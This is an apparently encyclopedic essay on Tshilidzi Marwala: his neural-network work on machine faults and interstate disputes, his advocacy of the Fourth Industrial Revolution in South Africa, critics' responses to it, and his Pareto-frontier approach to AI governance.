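# Tshilidzi Marwala on AI governance, regulation and the Global South

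## Neural networks applied to machines, wars and markets, 2000 to 2019

Tshilidzi Marwala (born 28 July 1971 in Duthuni, a village in South Africa's Limpopo province) is an engineer and artificial intelligence researcher. Since 1 March 2023 he has been Rector of the United Nations University, the UN's research and postgraduate teaching body, with the rank of UN Under-Secretary-General. His university biography, *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala*, lists a first degree from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, a master's in mechanical engineering from the University of Pretoria and a doctorate from Cambridge. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial College London, worked at South African Breweries from 2001 to 2003, and taught at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg until 2008. He then moved to the University of Johannesburg, where he rose from dean of engineering to head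 of the university.

Marwala is now best known for his views on how governments should handle AI, but he spent most of his career building models. He applied one set of techniques first to vibrating cylinders and later to wars and stock markets.

### Faults in machines

Marwala's Cambridge thesis, *Fault Identification Using Neural Networks and Vibration Data* (2000), addressed the difficulty of detecting structural faults from vibrations. A cracked structure vibrates differently from a sound one, but measurement noise and small differences in manufacture hide the change. A neural network is a model that learns from examples to map inputs to outputs by adjusting numerical weights. For fault detection, the inputs are numbers that summarise a vibration, and the output is a diagnosis. The engineer supplies many examples with known diagnoses, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights a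 little to reduce the network's error. The trained network can then diagnose structures outside the examples, without anyone having to write down the physics that connects a crack to a change in vibration.

Later work on cylinders used the same approach. *Fault Classification in Cylinders Using Multilayer Perceptrons, Support Vector Machines* (2007) describes a system in which accelerometers record the vibration, a processing stage condenses the recording, and a classifier sorts the result into types of fault. In *Fault Classification using Pseudomodal Energies and Neuro-fuzzy modelling*, Marwala, Tettey and Chakraverty (2007) combined a neural network with "if-then" rules. They trained the model on all the cases but one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every case. It classified 91.62% of the cases correctly, more than the ordinary layered network they had used before. An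 engineer who doubts such a model can test it by damaging a cylinder on purpose, but Marwala's next field did not allow that kind of test.

### Predicting disputes between states

Marwala and the political scientist Monica Lagazio applied neural networks to militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Each example in their data is a pair of states in a given year. The output is 1 if a dispute began that year and 0 if none did.

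Seven inputs describe the pair of states. Five come from the realist school, which explains war by power and geography: whether the two states are allies, whether they share a border, the distance between their capitals, whether either is a major power, and "capability", the ratio of the stronger state's combined population, industry and military power to the weaker's. The other two come from the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who expected republics and commerce to bring peace. "Democracy" scores the less democratic state from −10 to 10, and "dependency" is trade between the two as a share of national income, measured for the state that depends on it less.

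The network itself is small. In symbols,

y = g(c + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ), where hⱼ = tanh(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ).

Each of ten hidden units h multiplies the seven inputs x by its own weights w, adds up the products and compresses the total. The output unit adds up the ten results, and the function g converts the sum to a number between 0 (peace) and 1 (dispute). The network has 91 adjustable numbers.

The data cover 1946 to 1992 and include only "politically relevant" pairs of countries, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a major power. Of 27,737 cases, 892 were the start of a dispute. Because disputes are rare, a network trained on the raw data could score well by always predicting peace, so the researchers trained on 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases and tested on the rest. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey, 2007) used hybrid Monte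 Carlo, which samples many sets of weights according to their probability given the data instead of choosing a single best set. *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management* (Habtemariam, Marwala and Lagazio, 2007) compared a conventionally trained network with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes.

| Model | Disputes caught, of 392 | False alarms, of 26,345 peaceful cases | Share of alarms that were real |
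|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, hybrid Monte Carlo | 286 (73%) | 6,851 | 4.0% |
| Neural network, conventional training | 297 (76%) | 6,881 | 4.1% |
| Support vector machine | 295 (75%) | 5,431 | 5.2% |

The support vector machine performed better than the neural network, mainly because it raised 1,450 fewer false alarms. It scored 0.84 against the network's 0.81 on a standard measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the difference was statistically significant.

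Disputes make up 1.5% of the test cases, and an alarm from any of the models makes a dispute about three times as likely. But only about one in 25 of the networks' alarms corresponds to a real dispute, partly because the balanced training set presents disputes as far more common than they are. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the researchers drew their training cases at random from the whole period. The same two states could therefore appear in both the training and test data, perhaps a year apart.

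### From prediction to control

Marwala and Lagazio proposed using their model to work out how to prevent conflict as well as to forecast it, much as engineers use a model of a machine to find the settings that will keep it stable. When the network predicts a dispute, a search algorithm varies the inputs that a government could influence until the output falls towards zero. They treated democracy, alliances, capability and trade dependency as the four controllable inputs.

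Marwala and colleagues ran this procedure on the 286 disputes that the network had correctly identified. Changing democracy alone "avoided" 90% of them, and changing alliances alone avoided 77%. Changing trade dependency alone, capability alone, or all four variables together avoided every dispute. Marwala (2017), in *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence*, gives 98% for dependency and 99% for capability, and advises policy makers to focus on democratisation and economic cooperation.

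These percentages measure the network's behaviour. An "avoided" dispute is one where the model's output moved from dispute to peace after its inputs were changed. The calculation uses no evidence from outside the model, so we cannot tell from it whether the two states would have stayed out of a fight. States that trust each other may trade more and fight less because of that trust, in which case imposing a trade agreement on two enemies might not have the effect the pattern suggests. The researchers lagged every input by a year to make a causal reading more plausible. This helps rule out the possibility that the dispute itself cut the trade, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, or governments seeing trouble coming and cutting their ties early.

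The models also differ in which inputs are most influential. In the control study's network, trade dependency ranks first. In the network of Habtemariam and colleagues, which has the same seven inputs, the same data and nearly the same accuracy, it ranks sixth, and raising it to its maximum in every case reduces the correctly predicted disputes only from 297 to 277. Their support vector machine behaves even more strangely, predicting far fewer disputes both when all capitals are as close together as possible and when all are as far apart as possible. Models that agree well enough on the cases in the data can still make different predictions for cases that nobody has observed, and a control procedure works by creating such cases.

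Some of the policy advice does not follow even if one accepts the model. In *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict* (2007), a paper first presented in 2004, Marwala and Lagazio recommended that states increase their capability through military spending. But the model's capability input is the ratio of the stronger state's capability to the weaker's. If both arm at the same rate, the ratio stays the same, and if the weaker state catches up, the ratio falls, which in this model makes conflict more likely. Governments also usually cannot change one input while holding the others constant, as the search algorithm can. The paper suggests embargoes as one way to promote democracy, for example, but an embargo reduces trade, which is also supposed to promote peace.

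*Rational Counterfactuals* (Marwala, 2014) describes a method that starts from something that happened and computes which change in the circumstances would best have produced the desired outcome. Applied to the conflict data, the method turns a predicted war into peace mainly by strengthening the alliance and, as the printed solution appears to show, by moving the two capitals much further apart. This solution is mathematically valid, but diplomats could not carry it out.

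Marwala's own writing on causality supports the objection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories*, Marwala and Hurwitz (2017) observe that people often mistake correlation for causation. They reject Granger causality, the best-known statistical test in economics, as "not causality at all but some measure of correlation". The test checks whether past values of one series improve the forecast of another. They write that experiment is the most reliable way to detect a cause. The conflict models were fitted to historical records, so by that standard they cannot support the control step. Marwala (2013) uses the word more loosely in *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalization of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making*, where he speaks of a "causal machine" and describes causality as what relates inputs to outputs, which any predictive model would satisfy.

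In the control study, Marwala and colleagues acknowledge that the model predicts too many false conflicts, note that capability changes only over decades, and advise against applying the results blindly. They leave the choice of policy to human experts. Marwala still urges similar caution about much newer systems. In *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, an interview that the United Nations published in July 2026, his advice on AI was to "always doubt it, always verify what it tells you".

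### Markets with fewer humans in them

In *Economic Modeling Using Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Marwala (2013) also objects to simple models in economics. Economists, he argues, have traditionally built linear models, in which the effect of two changes together is just the sum of their separate effects. Neural networks can represent interactions that such models miss. Marwala also applies the control idea to economics. In one of his recurring examples, a network predicts inflation from interest rates and other variables, and a search then looks for the interest rate that yields the desired inflation. This is risky because, as the economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976, people adjust their expectations when policy changes, so a relationship estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

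Marwala's larger claim is about how economic theory changes when machines make the decisions. It builds on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that information, time and computing power limit decisions. Simon concluded that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. In 2013 Marwala argued that technology can extend these limits, and called the result flexibly-bounded rationality. Signal processing removes noise from the data, statistical methods estimate missing values, and a machine unaffected by hunger or anger replaces the inconsistent human brain.

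In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory: Skynet in the Market* (2017), Marwala and Evan Hurwitz, whose doctorate he had supervised, argued that AI makes markets more efficient, meaning that prices reflect the available information more fully. In many transactions one side knows more than the other, as when someone sells a used car. AI narrows this gap by making it easier for the less informed side to find out what it needs to know. *Artificial Intelligence and Asymmetric Information Theory* (2015) describes a market in which only machines trade. Unequal information almost disappears there, and the number of trades drops sharply because traders have few advantages left to exploit.

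Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz had identified a problem with that limit in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Information costs money to gather, so a trader will pay for it only if it brings a profit at the expense of traders who know less. If prices revealed everything, the others could learn it from prices for free, and the trader who paid would lose money. Everyone would then stop paying, and prices would stop containing the information. A market can therefore settle only where prices reveal part of what informed traders know and leave them enough of an advantage to cover the cost of gathering it. Researchers on AI trading still cite the paper, for example in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026).

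Part of Marwala and Hurwitz's argument still holds. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices also become more informative if AI makes information cheaper, and Grossman and Stiglitz too expected thin trading when information is very cheap. But their argument rules out a perfectly efficient market as long as data, computing power and skilled staff cost anything, so a market of machines would still need some machines to have better information than others.

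Marwala and Hurwitz's own examples also give reason to doubt that AI narrows the information gap between buyers and sellers. They point out that a company like Amazon can use AI to estimate each customer's demand and set an individual price. The seller then learns far more about the buyer than the buyer learns about the seller, so the gap may well widen. Hurwitz is also known for teaching a computer to bluff at cards, and software that wins by hiding what it holds does little to make information more equal. Whether AI narrows the gap seems to depend on who owns it and what they want it for, which the theory doesn't consider.

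Marwala later applied this approach to political science in *Artificial Intelligence, Game Theory and Mechanism Design in Politics* (2023). Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and works back to the rules that would make self-interested players produce it. Marwala and Hurwitz had already described mechanism design as a kind of control problem.

### Whether a machine can be rational

Whether machines can make markets more rational depends on what rationality is and whether a machine can have it. Marwala addressed these questions in three short conceptual essays between December 2018 and early 2019. The essays report no experiments.

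In *The limit of artificial intelligence*, Marwala (2018) defines rationality as making logical decisions so as to maximise utility, the decision maker's measure of benefit. A fully rational machine would need complete information, a perfect model and certainty that it had found the best option. Marwala argues that machines have none of these. Data are always incomplete, and models only approximate reality, which is what the statistician George Box meant when he said that all models are wrong. Most practical problems are also non-convex, which means that a solution can be better than all similar ones without being the best overall, so a machine that finds one cannot be certain that no better solution exists. Marwala concludes that machines can never be fully rational but can be more rational than humans, and that they improve as computing power grows.

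The conclusion is plausible, but parts of the argument are not well supported. Marwala writes that a wrong premise cannot lead to a rational outcome, but an inaccurate map can still show the shortest road. Contrary to the argument, methods such as branch and bound routinely confirm the best solution to a non-convex problem by discarding whole regions proven to contain no better answer, although this can take an enormous amount of time. The claim that machines outdo humans rests on their consistency and speed, but a machine can be consistently wrong.

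In *Can rationality be measured?*, Marwala (2018) proposes measuring the rationality of a decision by multiplying the accuracy of the model by the ratio of the result achieved to the best possible result. A model that is 90% accurate, used in a search that attains 80% of the best result, would score 0.72. Because calculating the ratio requires knowing the best result, Marwala restricts the measure to convex problems. But on these problems a competent search finds the best result, so the ratio is 1 and the score is simply the model's accuracy. Accuracy can be a poor guide. In the conflict data, a model that always predicted peace would never warn of a dispute, but it would be right in 98.5% of the test cases, against 74% for Marwala's network, and would therefore be rated more rational.

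The formula also reverses Marwala's position from 2013, when he insisted that rationality is all or nothing and that nobody can quantify it. He gave the example of a man with a heart condition who consults both a cardiologist and an astrologer, and considered him irrational, not half rational. The 2018 paper does not mention this change.

The last of the three, Marwala (2019), *Relative rationality*, argues that machine rationality is subjective. When two options are equally good, such as two flights to Cairo with the same price and comfort, the machine has to pick at random, though that looks more like arbitrariness than subjectivity. His example from aircraft design is stronger. A heavier aircraft is sturdier but burns more fuel, so the designer faces a Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no goal can be improved without worsening another. Optimisation can find the frontier but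 cannot determine which point to choose, because that depends on how much weight somebody gives to strength and to fuel. Marwala adds that the number of variables in a model involves a similar choice, and that machines trained on data from subjective humans inherit their subjectivity. The point about weights matters most for his later work, because it means that a calculation that may look purely technical includes a human judgement.

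### Students and collaborators

A group of students did much of this research, first at the Witwatersrand and then at the University of Johannesburg. Eyasu Habtemariam was a master's student when he compared the two conflict models. Fulufhelo Nelwamondo, who took his doctorate under Marwala, worked with him on missing data. One of the group's methods trains a network to reproduce its own inputs, so it learns how the variables are related, and then searches for the missing value that lets the network reproduce the whole record with the least error. This is the "correlation machine" of Marwala's theory of decision making.

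Vukosi Marivate is probably the best known of Marwala's former students in AI today. Marwala supervised his master's degree at the Witwatersrand, and Michael Littman supervised his doctorate at Rutgers University in New Jersey, though some listings count him among Marwala's doctoral students. Marivate went on to work on language technology for African languages. He co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, which supports machine learning communities across Africa, and the Masakhane Research Foundation, which builds open datasets and tools for the continent's languages.

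## The Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Africa, 2017 to 2023

The Fourth Industrial Revolution is the name Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, uses for the economic change that AI, robotics, biotechnology and connected devices are causing. He popularized the phrase in 2015 and 2016. By the usual count, steam drove the first industrial revolution, electricity and mass production the second, and semiconductors, computers and the internet the third. Schwab held that the newer technologies are merging the physical, digital and biological worlds, faster and more widely than anything before them.

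The phrase caught on in South Africa from 2017. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2023), an article in the South African Journal of Science, attributes this partly to advocacy by the University of Johannesburg, which Marwala led from January 2018. Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand who does not believe the revolution exists, calls Marwala the idea's leading South African advocate (*Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, 2023).

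### The case for hurrying

*Closing the Gap* (Pan Macmillan, 2020) is Marwala's popular book on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. It covers the earlier industrial revolutions and South Africa's position in each, then explains AI and its uses in banking, mining and medicine.

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, with Marwala as deputy chair, made the historical argument officially in its *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020). The commission wrote that South Africa is the most industrialised country in Africa, but that exploitation and exclusion kept it from the full benefits of the first three industrial revolutions and most of its people stayed poor. It argued that a country has to take an active part in an industrial revolution to progress, and that latecomers have a better chance than before because the current revolution is still young and its technologies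 cross borders easily. To show that Africans never lacked the ability, the commission pointed to Mapungubwe, a southern African kingdom that was mining gold and trading abroad by the twelfth century.

Marwala (2023) applied the same reasoning to AI in *Resistance Is Futile*, the text of that December's Mapungubwe Annual Lecture. He argued that, with growth below 1% and unemployment above 30%, the greater danger for South Africa was falling behind, and that AI might let the country "leapfrog" some stages of development. He called for AI teaching, research centres that work on local problems, open public data, and the energy and water systems these require.

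In the lecture, Marwala cites the 2022 census, in which 31.8% of people aged five and over were attending an educational institution, as a sign of "knowledge gaps". This is weak evidence, because the figure covers adults of every age and so mostly reflects how young the population is. His comparison of school and tertiary attendance is stronger. Of those attending, 86.8% were at school and 5.8% in tertiary education, a ratio of 15 to 1. School lasts about four times as long as a degree, so pupils would outnumber students even if everyone went on to university, but by much less than 15 to 1.

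### The university as a test case

In 2017 Marwala and his colleague Bo Xing predicted a new kind of university with virtual classrooms, laboratories, libraries and teachers. Marwala made the Fourth Industrial Revolution the University of Johannesburg's strategy and introduced courses in AI and in African thought for students of all subjects. In late 2022 he announced that AI literacy would be compulsory for every student, according to Hypertext (2022).

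The results Marwala (2023) reports in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived* are changes in how the university worked. It piloted online degrees, replaced site visits with simulations, tracked students' progress through the teaching platform Blackboard and made more use of digital assistants in administration. These are signs that the university adopted the technology. The economic argument also depends on students learning more or finding work more easily, but Marwala gives no figures for either.

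### The Presidential Commission

President Cyril Ramaphosa chaired the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which was asked to identify policies that would make South Africa globally competitive, according to the Presidency's *President appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*. ITWeb's *Industry heavyweights appointed to 4IR commission* (2019) lists 30 members, including the chief executives of the phone company Vodacom and the broadcaster MultiChoice. The commission started work in May 2019. Marwala and the communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, handed its report to Ramaphosa in August 2020, according to the Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). Cabinet approved the report the next month, according to SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020), and the government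 published it in October.

The law firm Michalsons (2020) summarised the eight recommendations. Marwala went through them again in his 2023 lecture, this time as advice about AI.

| Commission, 2020 | Marwala's lecture, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Invest in people, with short qualifications that workers can add up over a lifetime | Educate South Africa on AI |
| Create an AI institute | Establish the National AI Institute |
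| Set up a platform for advanced manufacturing and new materials | Use AI to reindustrialise |
| Secure public data and make it available | Develop a data institute |
| Offer incentives for future industries and applications | Offer incentives for adopting AI |
| Build Fourth Industrial Revolution infrastructure | Build AI infrastructure |
| Review, amend and create policy and legislation | Educate lawmakers on AI |
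| Set up a coordination council in the Presidency | Develop the capacity to implement |

The last two became vaguer. It is much harder to check whether lawmakers are educated or capacity is developed than whether a government has amended a law or set up a council. The commission itself had asked for clear accountability and a timetable that the public could monitor. It also made the practical suggestion that the state, as the country's largest buyer, could create a first market for new industries through its purchases.

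The AI institute is the clearest case of a recommendation that the government carried out. The University of Johannesburg (UJ), Tshwane University of Technology (TUT) and the communications department launched it on 30 November 2022, according to UJ's *UJ, TUT and Department of Communications and Digital Technologies launch AI Institute* (2022). UJ's *South Africa’s new National Artificial Intelligence Institute can help transform our economy* describes its purpose as providing a common base for applying AI across industries. TUT's hub was launched separately in March 2023, and the South African Government's *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches the Tshwane University of Technology Hub* presents it, too, as the commission's work. In his lecture, Marwala listed the institute among the country's achievements, along with investment in broadband, data centres and training schemes, but he did not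 list a data institute or a coordination council.

Legislation was slower. In motoring.co.za's *Governance in Covid-19 and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Marwala had proposed that every ministry review and update its own laws, and that legislators receive training in science. The communications department published a National AI Policy Framework in October 2024, four years after the commission's report. The OECD's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute of South Africa* describes the framework as a first step toward a national AI policy.

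### COVID-19 as proof

Marwala made his case to the public mainly through newspaper columns. He wrote eight on the commission's recommendations alone. The second, *SA must have a stake in developing AI technology* (Marwala, 2020), drew on a Pentagon report to list conditions for acceptable AI, including that it be reliable, free of bias and under human control.

Marwala's favourite evidence for the revolution came from the pandemic. *Covid-19 has forced us into the fast lane of the 4IR super-highway* (Marwala, 2020) begins with a Facebook chat in which students, stuck at home for two months, asked what had become of the revolution their vice-chancellor kept "preaching" about. He answered with examples. South Africans used GovChat, a platform that connects people to government services, to alert health authorities by phone, and officials used the data to look for hotspots. The Council for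 Scientific and Industrial Research, a state laboratory, helped build a dashboard that pooled information for the government's COVID-19 council. The state worked with Telkom and Samsung to trace possible infections from phone location data, and the university's library made face shields on 3D printers. Marwala also worked with Rendani Mbuvha to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in South Africa.

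Reports sent by phone can miss illness among people without phones. Marwala acknowledged in the column that access was unequal, but he did not connect this to the quality of the hotspot data or discuss how phone tracing could affect privacy.

Many of his other examples are internet software, such as Microsoft Teams, Slack, Trello, TeamViewer and WhatsApp. These tools kept offices and lectures going, but the third industrial revolution had already produced software of this kind. In 2023 Marwala wrote that the pandemic had taken people beyond the mere connectivity of that earlier period. His X-ray algorithms support that claim, but the office software does not.

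### Jobs

Marwala has never denied that automation destroys jobs. In a talk he gave as vice-chancellor, reported by ITWeb, he told computing professionals that some workers would inevitably become obsolete. He said of weighing unemployment against automation, "It's not really a balancing act," and argued that South Africa needed capital and competitiveness.

Marwala was more cautious in the 2023 lecture. He said that automating repetitive tasks cuts costs and makes firms more competitive, but can also raise unemployment and widen inequality. He expected new jobs in AI development, data science and AI ethics, and wanted workers to retrain for them.

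The commission relied on a 2018 World Economic Forum forecast that 75 million jobs worldwide might be disrupted by 2022 while 133 million new roles emerged. The new roles would involve less low-skilled, repetitive and manual work. The commission reported that domestic workers are the largest group of employees in South Africa, and that only about 12% of people there have a qualification beyond school. The world could therefore gain jobs overall while South Africa lost them. Job counts also leave out pay. Moll, in *Fourth industrial revolution*, argues that more and more people are ending up in insecure service work and that most workers gain too little from it.

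The commission expected an initial loss of jobs. It recommended retraining, social protection, collective representation of workers and employers, and new labour and tax laws for gig work and cross-border online work. It also asked whether people should have to work at all, since income may come to depend less on work. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the view that there is no trade-off, because social protection costs money and taxing automated firms to pay for it may make them less competitive.

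### Whether there is a fourth revolution

Moll argues that the technologies people associate with the Fourth Industrial Revolution developed gradually out of the third, and that nothing since has amounted to a break from it. He went through more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles to identify these technologies, then traced where the main ones came from. A neural network that could learn patterns dates from 1957, the first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in a Connecticut foundry in 1961, and the internet dates from 1969.

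However, an industrial revolution begins when a technology changes the economy, which can be long after its invention. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, decades before the usual dates for the first industrial revolution. Moll applies a stricter test, that an industrial revolution must transform every part of society. In the fourth industrial revolution, he sees only a continuation of trends that computers had already started, such as insecure work and growing gaps in wealth.

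Marwala replied in the same issue. He wrote that the third industrial revolution made infrastructure digital, that the fourth makes it intelligent, and that machines may eventually exceed human intelligence. He granted that the technology may be an evolution of what came before, but held that the scale of its effects makes it a revolution. Moll had remarked that talk of the revolution had come to dominate business, politics and universities. Marwala treats this dominance as further evidence of the revolution, which is his weakest argument because it shows only that the idea is popular.

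In *Scientific revolution, industrial revolution, technological revolution or revolutionary technology?*, Moll (2023) answered that Marwala uses "revolution" too loosely. He listed examples from *Closing the Gap*, including a Mercedes-Benz app that warns tired drivers, Instagram's shopping features and tap-and-go payment on a Johannesburg commuter train. He wrote that the pandemic plainly increased the use of digital technology, but that this increase does not amount to a new industrial revolution.

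Moll was less convincing when he wrote that even sophisticated computers are incapable of common sense. He supported this with a line about "today's computers" from a 1986 book by David Rumelhart and James McClelland. They were arguing for neural networks, the approach behind the language models that now handle a great deal of everyday reasoning. Marwala had a better sense than Moll of where machine intelligence was going.

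Marwala and Moll disagree mostly about the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Both accept that the technology is changing quickly and that it grew out of earlier computing. Little in Marwala's own lecture depends on the term, since he could replace it with "AI" and keep all eight recommendations. Moll makes a more serious charge in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, arguing that the phrase works as an ideology that serves the interests of social and economic elites. That charge would matter even if there were a revolution, because it concerns who decides how a country responds.

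### Who benefits, and what comes first

Saleem Badat, a former vice-chancellor of Rhodes University, had raised that question within days of Marwala's COVID-19 column. In *The 4IR super-highway*, Badat (2020) objected that Marwala had divided everyone into people who acknowledge the revolution and people who dismiss it. He wrote that many critics accept that the technology is useful and want to know who will gain from it. He called the commission's terms of reference entirely technical and noted that the commission had no recognised scholars from the humanities or social sciences.

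Marwala (2020), in *Education in the fourth industrial revolution*, conceded much of this, agreeing that the subject is a human matter and that leaving out social scientists is counterproductive. The commission's report, published that October, does discuss inequality, work and social protection at some length. But Marwala also repeated that the revolution will permeate our lives however we respond, and three years later he called his lecture *Resistance Is Futile*. He did not really answer Badat's main point, that a democracy can choose which technologies to adopt and on what terms.

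Moll thought both men had forgotten Africa. In the Daily Maverick's *The first three industrial revolutions stripped Africa bare*, he argued that the continent had taken part in every industrial revolution, on terrible terms. Enslaved Africans grew the cotton for Britain's mills, and traders used the cloth to buy more slaves. Colonial conquest accompanied the second revolution's demand for rubber, copper and palm oil. In the third, global firms came to Africa for cheap labour, and some Ethiopian garment workers earned as little as 450 rand a month.

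This objection is harder for Marwala than the one about words. If Africa was inside the earlier revolutions and still lost, joining the next one is not enough. Marwala partly answers this in IOL's *Fourth industrial revolution presidential commission hands over landmark report to Ramaphosa*, where he urges South Africans to build the technologies and not only use them, which would at least change the terms on which they take part. Moll is also closer to Marwala than his tone suggests, since he thinks South Africa and Nigeria still have a chance if they can adapt to the digital economy.

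Alison Gillwald, who ran the policy institute Research ICT Africa, criticised the government and the commission. Gillwald (2019) argues in *4IR in SA is too important* that advanced technology will amplify existing inequality unless policy changes first. She complained that the commission was setting up the same working committees, led by similar business leaders, as an earlier review of communications policy whose results had yet to become law. She also criticised a consultancy's report to the government, which forecast four million additional jobs within a decade but gave no sources or method. South Africa had been creating 270,000 to 300,000 jobs a year, while about 700,000 young people entered the labour market. Even if the forecast came true, the extra 400,000 jobs a year would barely cover the new entrants and would not reduce existing unemployment.

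Access was just as uneven. The commission put internet users at 54% of the population, and Gillwald wrote that many of those online could afford only limited use. Marwala (2020), in *Covid-19 has accelerated global adoption of 4IR and online shopping*, reported that 34% of people worldwide were shopping online more than before the pandemic, compared with 16% of South Africans. He blamed the digital divide and the layout of cities under apartheid.

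Gillwald and Marwala differ on priorities. In *Addressing SA’s extreme digital inequality*, a University of Cape Town article also carried by TechCentral, Gillwald argued that the government and foreign donors had moved money and attention to the Fourth Industrial Revolution and away from duller work such as extending broadband, making access affordable and teaching digital skills. Marwala also asks for these measures in his 2023 lecture, alongside AI centres, research spending and incentives for business. But he doesn't rank them, and a government whose economy is barely growing has to choose which to pay for first.

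## Governing AI as a set of trade-offs, 2023 to 2026

After moving to the United Nations University in March 2023, Marwala made trade-offs in governing AI his main subject. People want several good things from AI but cannot have all of them in full, and he calls choosing between them the balancing problem. In his *ICEGOV Keynote* (2024), given at a conference on electronic government, he described the problem broadly as how to advance innovation while keeping human rights and dignity central.

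Marwala's *The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats these trade-offs more technically. Developers optimise an AI system for specific goals, but the people it affects care about several, some of which conflict. For example, a diagnostic system may become more accurate with more patient data, but collecting the data puts patients' confidentiality at risk. People also rank the goals differently. Marwala expects a developer to care most about precision, a regulator about safety and impartiality, and a user about privacy.

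### The Pareto frontier and the ten steps

Marwala's main tool is the Pareto frontier, which he had already applied to aircraft design. An option is on the frontier if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

To choose between options on the frontier, one needs a payoff function, which combines the goals into a single score. In its simplest form, with two goals,

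U = αA + βT,

where A is accuracy, T is transparency, and the weights α and β express how much each goal matters. Marwala's procedure for improving an AI system has ten steps:

1. Name the goals, both the good values to increase (such as accuracy) and the negative consequences to reduce (such as privacy breaches).
2. Choose a measure for each one.
3. Collect data on the current system.
4. Look for Pareto improvements, meaning changes that raise a good value without worsening any negative consequence.
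5. Make those changes, starting with the ones that gain most and disrupt least.
6. Measure everything again, and repeat steps 4 and 5.
7. In complicated cases, use multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several goals.
8. Check the changes against ethical norms and regulations.
9. Ask users, developers, ethicists and the public about the effects, and revise the goals and measures.
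10. Record the choices and the reasons for them.

In an invented example, a hospital can choose between four diagnostic systems, each scored from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for transparency.

| System | Accuracy | Transparency | Payoff, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Payoff, weights 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.755 | **0.918** |
| B | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.824 | 0.904 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.795 | 0.883 |
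| D | 0.85 | 0.85 | **0.850** | 0.850 |

B dominates C, so the hospital can discard C whatever its priorities. The other three are all on the frontier, and the best choice among them depends on the weights. D has the highest payoff when accuracy gets less than about 78% of the weight, A when it gets more than about 91%, and B in between.

Steps 4 to 6 also favour whatever the hospital already has. If it starts with C, it will switch to B and then stop, because moving to A or D would make something worse. If it starts with A, it will never switch. For trade-offs that remain, Marwala recommends using Pareto efficiency to ensure that no loss is unacceptable. But every point on the frontier is Pareto efficient, so this criterion cannot determine which losses are acceptable.

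His healthcare example has this difficulty. He proposes explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing how a model reached its output, and prefers changes that add much transparency for little loss of accuracy. He also writes that healthcare should not tolerate any sacrifice in patient care. Moving from A to B would double transparency but reduce accuracy by three points. The move satisfies his first rule but breaks the second if less accurate diagnoses mean worse care.

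### Who sets the weights

Marwala had accepted in 2019 that optimisation cannot pick a point on the frontier. Two of the ten steps might help with the choice. Multi-criteria analysis can turn people's priorities into weights and show how much the ranking depends on them, but somebody has to supply the priorities. Stakeholders can do so through feedback, but they will disagree, and the procedure has no rule for combining their answers. Suppose patients put 60% of the weight on accuracy and developers put 95%. A simple average selects D, but counting developers twice selects B. Whoever decides how much each group counts therefore strongly influences the result, though Marwala's last step, recording the reasons, at least lets the public see the weights and argue about them.

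Some values have to be treated as constraints rather than weights. In an article for the United Nations University, *We Need Effective Governance to Shape AI for Good* (2024), Marwala wrote that AI's collective benefits should never override individual rights. A weighted sum could let them do so, because a large enough gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another, whereas a constraint rules options out before anyone scores them. If the law required a transparency score of at least 0.5, the hospital could not buy A, and B would win even with 95% of the weight on accuracy.

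Marwala is inconsistent about fairness. In section 1.2 of the book he writes, correctly, that Pareto efficiency ignores fairness unless someone adds it as a goal or a constraint. Giving every scanner in a country to one hospital can be efficient if any other allocation would leave that hospital worse off. In section 1.4 he writes that Pareto optimality brings fairness into utilitarianism, the theory that the best action produces the most well-being overall. But an outcome with the greatest possible total is already Pareto optimal, because otherwise someone could gain at nobody's expense and the total would rise. He seems to mean that AI should leave nobody worse off than before. That rule would protect people from new harm but still allow all the gains to go to the rich.

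The confusion may arise because economists usually use the frontier to show trade-offs between people, while engineers use it to show trade-offs between goals. A frontier between accuracy and transparency does not show who benefits, and a system that is 92% accurate overall could be much less accurate for one group of patients.

### Goals and tools

Most of the book covers pairs that Marwala thinks need balancing, including transparency and truth, self-regulation and government regulation, local and global rules, and digital and quantum computing. He applies these to medicine, finance and the conflict models of his earlier career.

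Some of these pairs are conflicting goals. For example, global rules make it easier for a company to work across borders, while local rules can suit local conditions better. In *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility* (October 2026), Marwala favours shared principles and compatible safeguards that leave countries room to decide for themselves, "not uniformity at all costs".

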